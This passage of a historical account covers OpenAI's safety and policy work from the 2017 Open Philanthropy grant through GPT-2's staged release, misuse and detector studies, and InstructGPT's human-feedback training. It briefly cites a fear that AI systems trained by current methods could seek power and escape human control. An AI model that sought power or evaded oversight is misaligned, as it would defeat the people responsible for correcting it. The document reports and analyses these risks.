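Despite the billion-dollar pledge, it is unclear how much other money OpenAI could count on. In the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter and stopped during talks about OpenAI's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt was arguing for one side, but if he was right, OpenAI lost a donor who had been giving twice as much a year as Open Philanthropy, and the grant became more important to it. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than thirty times the whole grant. It is therefore reasonable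 to think that the grant helped OpenAI through two difficult years and had little direct effect after that.

The grant's endorsement of OpenAI may have lasted longer. Some defenders of the grant concede that its main danger was encouraging people who feared AI to work at OpenAI, including on making its models more powerful.

Karnofsky still defended the grant when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions.

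### Four years on the board

It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved with the seat, because outsiders cannot check either of the two accounts below. A person who had discussed it with him said he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand account, an Open Philanthropy employee credited the arrangement with good changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing.

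During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI published alignment research and set up a policy team, as he had hoped. But Amodei and Christiano were already working on alignment before he arrived, and their main paper on human preferences came out only three months after the grant. Karnofsky may have had more influence on the policy work, which was newer, although the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

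The conflict of interest became acute when Dario and Daniela Amodei left to start Anthropic. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, a New York Times article quoted by Willison, cites three people familiar with the matter who said that the researchers who left had first asked the board, unsuccessfully, to remove Altman. Karnofsky was one of eight directors at the end of 2020, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were three of the others, so he could not have forced the decision. He was also married to Daniela Amodei by then. An outside director with a special responsibility for safety might have been a useful judge of such a dispute, but Karnofsky was too close to one side to be neutral.

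Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start a competitor, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. On 8 September, OpenAI (2021) announced that Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, was joining the board. Toner, whom Karnofsky had managed at Open Philanthropy, replaced him. Outside observers believed that Open Philanthropy kept no formal right to a seat after he left. It had to hope that OpenAI would keep appointing directors who shared its concerns.

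Toner later said that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter in November 2022. The directors therefore could not weigh the risks before the release, so five years after the grant the board had little practical control over OpenAI's most important product.

A year later Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. She said in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview republished by Kanebridge News, that they had lost trust in him and that safety was not the reason. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its employees, who rebelled. Altman returned within days, and Toner resigned.

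### Christiano returns to OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Christiano would join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's own board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has final authority over new models. If so, its members, including Christiano, have a power that the published terms of the 2017 grant did not give Karnofsky.

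Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He was still an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the US government tests advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. OpenAI therefore gained a safety expert, but the government lost his help with that work.

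In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he joined. His rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI was 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He mainly feared that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and improve very quickly, while developers still trained them by methods that could lead them to seek power. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it tried hard enough.

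Christiano also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside. This only partly answers the objection Hoffman raised nine years earlier, because OpenAI's announcement presented Christiano as an independent voice who would strengthen its governance, and many more people will hear about the appointment than will read his statement.

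### Which teams would have existed anyway?

DeepMind would probably have studied safety without any outside campaign, because Legg had feared the technology from the beginning. But its team might have looked quite different without the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute, because DeepMind would have had fewer candidates who already knew the subject.

The grant may have helped OpenAI's safety team grow, but it did not start it. Amodei had been at OpenAI for about eight months when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, and OpenAI had itself asked for safety funding. OpenAI itself seems much less likely to have existed without the worries that Bostrom and others had spread, because Musk backed the lab partly out of fear of what Google might do with AGI. Those worries therefore helped create another powerful competitor as well as a safety team.

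The AI risk community had much less to do with the ethics teams at Google and other large companies. Those teams drew on research into fairness and discrimination, and on public anger about products already in use. They would almost certainly have existed even if Open Philanthropy had never made a grant.

Outsiders probably made the most difference to OpenAI's policy work. Brundage came from Oxford, and Karnofsky had promised to use his board seat to press for policy analysis. OpenAI would eventually have needed people to deal with governments, but without this help it might have waited until it had a product to sell.

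## OpenAI's policy team and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had no product for its policy staff to defend in 2018, so they could work on what the lab should do with its own research when it might help criminals and propagandists as well as everyone else. The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version. It published the full version nine months later, and researchers argued over whether the delay achieved anything.

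### From communications to policy

Jack Clark led OpenAI's policy work. He was still Strategy and Communications Director when he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April 2018, but he was policy director by August 2019. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) describes the policy work only briefly, as dealing with "some of the challenges and opportunities of the technology", and lists it alongside new algorithms, software for other researchers, safety research and a program that played the video game Dota 2.

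He wanted officials and researchers to meet more often, and he offered to hold a workshop in Washington on the misuse of AI. He also wanted more money for doctoral students and retraining, and a government agency to measure how fast AI was progressing. He did not ask Congress to regulate AI companies, but he suggested that it might revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technology until 1995.

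Clark thought that traditional controls would not work on AI because software spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world. He wanted developers to look at their work as an attacker would, and to think carefully before releasing anything that people could easily misuse. If researchers agreed on such norms first, governments could later turn them into law. But the norms would bind only those who accepted them, and the release of GPT-2 soon tested that weakness.

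Miles Brundage joined OpenAI later in 2018; on 25 April that year, Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* still introduced him as a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute. According to his website, he started as a research scientist on the policy team and later became OpenAI's head of policy research. He had already worked with Clark on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Amanda Askell also worked with them. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview from the day of the GPT-2 announcement, the three discussed how OpenAI might make things worse.

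The malicious-use report covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For example, a criminal can send the same crude email to a million people, or spend hours studying one victim and writing a convincing message. A program that did the studying and writing could send convincing messages to a million people. They also warned that someone could sway public opinion by spreading AI-generated text on social media. A year later, OpenAI gave this as a reason for withholding GPT-2.

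"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", by Miles Brundage and colleagues, said AI researchers should learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often warn the software's maker before they publish it. It also recommended controlled access, which could mean licensing a system that stayed on the lab's own computers. OpenAI later tried versions of both ideas. The paper did not cover the danger that competing labs might neglect safety in a race, although it called that danger real and urgent.

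### The Charter

OpenAI addressed the race in its Charter, a statement of principles that The Next Web covered on 10 April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Clark presented it to Congress at the end of his testimony on 18 April.

One clause weakened the founders' promise to encourage publication. OpenAI still counted publishing most of its research as a public good, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI did not specify in the clause how it would decide what was too dangerous to publish, or who would make the decision.

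Under another clause, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A promise to stop competing and help a rival could make a race less dangerous, because a lab that expects such help has less reason to skip safety tests to stay ahead. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the other lab was careful enough and close enough to success, and people at one AI lab rarely think a competitor is more responsible. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It was therefore promising to build an organisation that could win the race, and then to stop competing near the end, when its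 staff and backers would have the most to lose.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which according to Index.vn do not repeat the promise to step aside. The publication clause had practical effects much earlier.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous language model, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To avoid low-quality pages, the researchers used pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. Given the beginning of a text, GPT-2 continues it in a similar style.

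OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The researchers were most interested in what the model could do without training for a particular task. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the previous record and at least 92% for people. It correctly predicted the last word of a passage 63.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the previous record and over 95% for people.

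About half of GPT-2's attempts were reasonable on topics that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but it did much worse on technical subjects. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. The researchers disclosed that they had chosen the published examples by hand.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails. Its researchers had already fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, after which it could write a review to match a chosen star rating. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of texts, made misuse harder to predict because people could adapt GPT-2 to whatever they wanted to build.

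OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. Clark and Brundage signed the announcement with the researchers who had built GPT-2. They quoted the Charter's clause on publishing and called the decision an experiment, adding, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

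### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, when it released the second version of the model, it announced a policy of *staged release*, in which a lab publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. The final report on GPT-2 presents staged release as OpenAI's choice in February, but the original announcement contains no plan to publish larger versions.

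| Date | Largest public version | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Large collections of text written by all four versions, and part of the training data |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A report on the risks and a model contract for sharing the system |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and an updated report |

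OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. Synced (2019) reported the full release on 5 November.

In May OpenAI judged that the second version was much less open to misuse than the full one, and that many others could already train a model as good as the second version. The first point is about how much harm a model can do, and the other is about whether withholding it would prevent that harm. The latter became more important as more groups built their own models.

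OpenAI also gave four outside partners access to the larger versions before releasing them publicly. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its text, and the University of Oregon tested it for bias. OpenAI's staff also ran small bias tests and found, for example, that GPT-2 usually made "the criminal" a man.

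The partners' contract gave OpenAI a lot of control. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) published its main terms. Partners could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was very limited.

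A safety review is reasonable when a paper could explain how to make propaganda. But a lab that chooses its own examiners and can delay their findings may not learn about its model's worst flaws, a problem that also arose with Google's reviews of its researchers' papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published embarrassing results.

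### Did readers believe it?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, a researcher at the non-profit Politiwatch, first tested GPT-2 as a human propagandist might use it. They gave it the beginning of a *New York Times* article and had each of the three larger versions write 20 continuations. A person then picked the three or four most readable. Solaiman and colleagues reported that readers found the stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. The figure was about 75% for the other two versions, statistically similar to that for real *Times* articles. In August OpenAI reported that in one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found the real ones credible.

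The second study had no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A simple program deleted stray advertisements and similar clutter. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people online for each version and showed each person one story. The readers rated the story from 1 to 4 on each of believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers converted the total into a score out of 10.

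The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was too small to rule out chance, although 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million version.

Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. One reader, though, objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. These readers were better educated than the American public, so other people might have been even easier to fool. But every story in the second study began with the same sentence about a distant event that few readers could check. The results provide little evidence about whether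 GPT-2 could mislead people on a subject they knew, or change what they believed.

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it wrote that this research had made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November it used the same research to support releasing the full version, citing the small improvement between the two largest versions. That reasoning is sound if the only question is how much more harm the full version could do than the previous one. But a lab that compares each model only with the previous one can, over many releases, end up publishing a model it would never have released all at once.

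### Extremist text and the trouble with detectors

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing, one on the manifestos of white supremacist attackers, one on speeches by the leader of Islamic State, and the other two on anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. The researchers had each model complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed it the last sentence of its answer, and repeated this until they had four connected passages. They collected about 50 such texts from each model.

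They then compared the most distinctive words and used a program to sort the texts by topic. Each model had picked up the vocabulary of its source, and the texts fell into fairly clear groups. In one odd failure, the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines, probably because one manifesto set out its opponents' arguments to refute them. The experiment showed that a small group could use GPT-2 to produce recognisable propaganda, but not that the propaganda would recruit anyone.

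Detection could have reduced this danger. OpenAI's first detector used only the words and pairs of words in a text. On text sampled from GPT-2's full vocabulary, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. When sampling was limited to the 40 most likely next words, its accuracy rose to 97% and 93%.

For the November release, Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, to detect GPT-2's output. It recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. It needed about 70 English words to reach 90%, so it was less reliable for short social media posts. Accuracy also depended on the training examples. Some detectors that were almost perfect on text GPT-2 had written using one method of choosing words did no better than guessing on text written using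 another.

A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them written by a language model, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine-written posts and 95% of the posts by people. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so only about 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be about 91%. OpenAI estimated that a working system would probably need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy.

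The Middlebury researchers hoped that even a weak detector could help. They tried one from Grover, a rival model built to write and detect fake news. It missed most of the fine-tuned models' text but hardly ever flagged human writing. They argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of one network's posts, experts would have reason to suspect a language model. This works only if the detector wrongly flags far fewer than 1% of human posts, and their small first test could not establish that.

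People could not reliably recognise machine-written text either. Solaiman and colleagues cited an experiment in which untrained readers recognised it 54% of the time, and 72% with a tool that highlighted unlikely words. The researchers expected websites to rely more on other clues, such as how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. These clues remain useful as language models improve because they do not depend on the quality of the text.

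### The search for misuse

OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They considered three groups of possible attackers: people with few skills, programmers who could build a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as government agencies.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing the misuse of GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had written the code to do it. Most of these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. They thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI had, by issuing its warning, drawn the attention of some of the people it was worried about.

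In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is good evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, who do not. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, and admitted they could not rule out misuse by such groups.

### Was it a stunt?

In February, some researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected the arguments in August. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the idea of gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had helped build Grover and had also released it in stages.

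The staged release of GPT-2 brought OpenAI publicity, but it was probably more than a publicity stunt. OpenAI had said in its Charter ten months earlier that it expected to publish less, and it later negotiated contracts, paid for studies and published results that reflected poorly on its detectors. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI could have been careful more quietly, by giving its partners the model first and announcing it once they had some results.

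Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop people copying it. He called models like GPT-2 the best tools for identifying their own text. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced Grover, had reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's November results count against that claim, because RoBERTa consistently made a better detector than a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Researchers could also train detectors without the full model, using text it had generated, which OpenAI had published in May. Cohen's point still applied to research that needed the model itself, such as studying how fine-tuning affects detection, which only OpenAI's partners could do on the full version.

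Withholding the model also hurt researchers with little money more than large companies, because only well-funded groups could afford to train one like it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this problem and wrote that private sharing should not put such researchers at too great a disadvantage.

The most common defence was that OpenAI was practising for more dangerous models. Clark told MIT Technology Review that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that if there were none, someone had to create them. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". OpenAI belonged to his organisation and he had helped to write the malicious-use report, so he was not neutral. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia who had less reason to favour OpenAI, thought the staged release had not been particularly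 useful for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

This defence does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, since practising a staged release is useful even when the model is safe. But OpenAI had presented its worries about GPT-2 as real, not as part of an exercise, and people might pay less attention to the next warning if they concluded that these were exaggerated.

### What the copies showed

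Other groups soon built similar models, which raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep such a model out of circulation. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large as GPT-2. OpenAI often could not find out how much progress other groups had made, because labs kept unpublished work private.

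Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, students at Brown, were not persuaded to hold back and published their copy in August, partly to show that it was possible. Once that copy was public, it no longer mattered how many other people had withheld theirs.

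Withholding GPT-2 had almost no effect on skilled groups, but it delayed everyone else's access to a public model of this size by about six months, three months less than OpenAI's own schedule. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one. They thought staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills.

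Even this delay probably didn't prevent much harm. In November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse, although the 774-million-parameter version and the Brown students' copy had been public for more than two months. If many amateurs had been waiting for a better model, some would probably have shown up on the forums by then.

The extra time was more useful for research. Between February and November, OpenAI and others built better detectors and measured how credible the text was. Several organisations also became more careful. The software company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and AI21 Labs released its own text generator only in a version the same size as the public GPT-2. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some experts still recommended staged release. It also described how the method can fail. In 2022 Stability AI at first let people use its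 image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, but someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### GPT-3 behind a service

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 it gave selected customers access through a commercial service. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, and customers sent in text and received GPT-3's continuation. This was close to the licensing system the malicious-use report had suggested in 2018.

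The arrangement let OpenAI watch how customers used GPT-3 and cut off anyone who misused it, which staged release can't do once people have downloaded a model. It also made OpenAI responsible for a danger that its own staff had pointed out. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues warned that someone would eventually build an easy public service for producing text in bulk, and that this would help attackers without technical skills. Seven months after the final GPT-2 release, OpenAI was building such a service, though it controlled who could join.

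OpenAI now had both safety and commercial reasons to withhold GPT-3. It had released GPT-2 for free after nine months, but if it had published GPT-3, customers could have run the model without paying. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell how much of the secrecy was for safety. Researchers without a copy of the model also needed OpenAI's permission to study it.

OpenAI kept the idea that the public needs time to adjust. In its 2026 principles, as quoted by Index.vn, it describes gradual deployment as a long-held strategy and argues that society must "contend with each successive level of AI capability". In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages until anyone could download the full model, but it later kept GPT-3 on its own computers.

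Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. His last role was senior adviser on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could say in published research. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to share more policy research as it published less of its other work. Rafieyan reported in *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI* that the company dissolved his team and moved its members to other parts of the company.

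## OpenAI's alignment team before ChatGPT, 2021 to 2022

OpenAI lost the people who had run its safety work when Dario Amodei and his colleagues left at the end of 2020. According to The Decoder, Amodei had been head of safety, and his sister Daniela had led safety and policy since May 2020. But several researchers who had trained language models on human feedback stayed, and OpenAI rebuilt its alignment team around them and a new leader from DeepMind. Within two years, OpenAI was using the team's method in its commercial models, and the team had published a plan to hand most alignment research over to AI.

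### The team under Jan Leike

The new leader, Jan Leike, joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He already knew the team's methods, because he had worked with Christiano and Amodei on the 2017 experiment with human preferences. He had also proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of other AI systems.

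At first Leike managed the team with Christiano, who left during 2021. By March 2022 Leike and Ryan Lowe led it. Seven people wrote the team's 2021 paper on summarising books, including Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon, who had worked on the earlier feedback experiments. Its 2022 paper on following instructions has twenty authors, nine of them marked as primary. Judging by these author lists, the core team was probably around ten people, compared with two in 2017, though such lists can include people from other teams and leave out members who were working on other projects.

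The team's stated purpose was to make AGI follow human intent, and it pursued this by working on the most capable models OpenAI already had. This approach let its researchers find out quickly whether an idea worked, but they acknowledged that it did not address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. The approach also brought the team close to OpenAI's business, because the team trained the same family of models that the company sold and used customers' requests as data.

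### How InstructGPT learned to follow instructions

GPT-3 predicts what text would come next on a web page, which is often not what a person typing an instruction wants. When researchers asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, much like a page of school exercises. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to do what the user asked. They called the result InstructGPT and built it in three steps:

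1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, the instructions or questions that people type into a model. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

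Ranking made better use of the labellers' time than the single comparisons of 2017. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers contains 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. But the comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled comparisons from all the rankings together, the reward model began to memorise its examples instead of learning a general pattern, so they processed each ranking as a unit.

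Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, where the company notified them that it might use their data for training. Nearly half of the prompts were requests to write something, such as a story, and only a small share had answers that a computer could easily mark. Over 96% of the data was in English.

### The labellers and their instructions

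OpenAI hired about 40 labellers as contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It selected people who did well on a test of recognising and answering sensitive prompts and who tended to agree with the researchers. Among the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Three quarters of respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

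OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT to put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said the evaluation priorities were what they really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues explained that training a model to refuse requests required difficult design decisions, because a refusal that suits one customer's application may be wrong for another's. They left this for later work.

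### Better answers from a smaller model

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to help it follow instructions.

Two checks gave similar results. The judges had also supplied the training data, so they might have been rewarding their own taste. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced none of the data and had not taken the selection test, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because they came from people already using a version of it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A remaining weakness is that the labellers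 had to guess what each customer wanted.

The model also became more truthful, though it is less clear by how much. In tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The researchers wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. In their results section, they called the same improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 of the same size.

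When the researchers told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Training had made the model more obedient, so its safety depended heavily on who was using it. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even if they could lead to real harm.

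InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspected that it had seen too few questions with false premises in training. It also wrote a long paragraph on why nobody could predict exactly what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball. The researchers thought this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labellers to reward modesty about what the model knew.

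### The alignment tax

The training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax*. The loss matters for safety because a developer who has to choose between a well-behaved model and a more capable one may choose the more capable one.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by having the model keep practising its old task, predicting ordinary text, during reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training maximised

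r − β log(π / ρ) + γ log π(ordinary text)

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting from ρ that the team had used on GPT-2 in 2019, except that ρ now stands for the model after step 1. The last term, which is new, rises when the model gives a high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight.

With this change, scores recovered on all the affected tests. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on one of them but still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Labellers liked its answers about as much as before. A simpler fix, raising β to keep the model closer to its starting point, reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores.

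### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues said that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a limited group of people, rather than to the "human values" that alignment researchers often write about. Labellers chose the answers, following instructions written by the researchers, who also settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers decided what the prompts were about, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees.

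These people can want different things. A customer may want a model that keeps visitors on a website as long as possible, which the visitors may not want. To save money, the researchers usually had only one labeller judge each comparison, so they could not see where people disagreed. They also pointed out that following the average labeller may be wrong for a text that mainly affects a minority, whose views perhaps should count for more.

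OpenAI's team did not claim that its labellers or customers were the right people to ask, and thought it impossible to train one system that satisfied everyone. The team suggested models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but this leaves open which groups get a model and what they may do with it. In 2018, DeepMind's researchers had set aside the question of whose values a model should follow, while OpenAI's team at least described the people who had decided it in practice.

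### Why the method became a product

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that the company claimed significant progress on making AI do what people want. OpenAI said in its announcement that the technique it used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came from its earlier alignment research. By August, RLHF was its main technique for aligning the language models it offered to customers.

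A safety method became a product because users pay for a model that follows their intentions. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. The human feedback took about 20,000 hours. Since this training improved answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did, OpenAI had a business reason to spend money on alignment.

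The arrangement also helped the research, because some customers complained that InstructGPT was less creative than GPT-3, something the team had not noticed in its benchmark tests. But commercial demand favours some kinds of alignment over others. Customers notice immediately when a model ignores an instruction, and they have less reason to complain when it obeys a harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a more obedient model is easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation. People in the AI risk community later disagreed over whether RLHF had also sped up AI development.

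### Summarising whole books

InstructGPT's labellers could read and judge an answer in minutes. The team also studied tasks where this is impossible, and its first large test was summarising novels. A person would have to read a whole book to judge one summary. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this would make each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

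OpenAI's alignment team split the task of summarising a book into smaller ones. A simple program cut the book into sections, and GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined several summaries together for the model to summarise again, and this repeated until one summary covered the whole book. If each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a novel of 100,000 words shrinks to 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. The model's input also included earlier summaries, which gave some context from the story so far. Labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, judging each only against the text the model had just summarised, so they never needed to read the book.

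For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's were much worse and often read like lists of events.

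Splitting up the book caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A clue in a detective story may look too trivial to include in a chapter summary, and a slow build-up of resentment may not appear in any single section. Mistakes also accumulated from one level of summary to the next. Training the model on every level produced no better results than training it only on the opening part of each book.

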